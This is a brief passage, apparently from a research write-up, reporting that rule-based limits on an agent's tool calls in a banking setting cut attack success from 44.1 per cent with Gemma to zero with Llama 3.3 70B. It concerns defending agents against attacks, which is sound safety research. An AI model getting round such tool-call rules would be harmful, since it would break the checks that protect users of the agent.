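Rules on tool calls depend much less on the model. When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemma with Llama 3.3 70B and kept the same banking rules, the attack success rate fell from 44.1 per cent to zero.
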